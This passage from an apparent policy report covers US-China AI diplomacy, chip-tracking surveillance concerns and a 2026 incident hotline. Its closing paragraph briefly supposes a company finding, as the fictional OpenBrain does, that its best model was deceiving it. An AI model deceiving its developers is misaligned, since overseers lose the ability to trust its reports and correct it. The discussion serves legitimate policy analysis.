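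Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that several critics called chip tracking an "Orwellian dystopia", and argues that this is greatly exaggerated. A rule that starts at 16 H100s would not affect ordinary people's computers. Concern about surveillance is more reasonable for limits on research, because interviews, undercover operations and software that monitors employees would affect scientists who had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more.

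### What Beijing and Washington have said

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's September essay, and *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, covered similar criticism. This was predictable, because an offer to slow down together is hard to believe when it comes with a request to cut off the other side's access to chips.

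Beijing is more open than Washington to talks about safety. On his visit to Washington in September, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western researchers in Beijing to call for international limits, including a rule that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Chinese officials haven't adopted that position, but their negotiators could point to respected experts at home who support international limits.

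The summit's agreements on AI were modest. The governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also agreed to improve military crisis communications. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

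Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also notes that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Neither the dialogue nor the hotline limits what anyone may build, and neither includes inspections.

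The hotline could still make a later agreement easier to keep. Monitors will sometimes mistake an accounting error or a power failure for cheating, and a quick explanation could stop the other country from restarting its own programme in response. However, each government decides what to report. If an American company discovered, as OpenBrain does, that its best model was deceiving it, telling China would also reveal that the US might be about to lose its lead.
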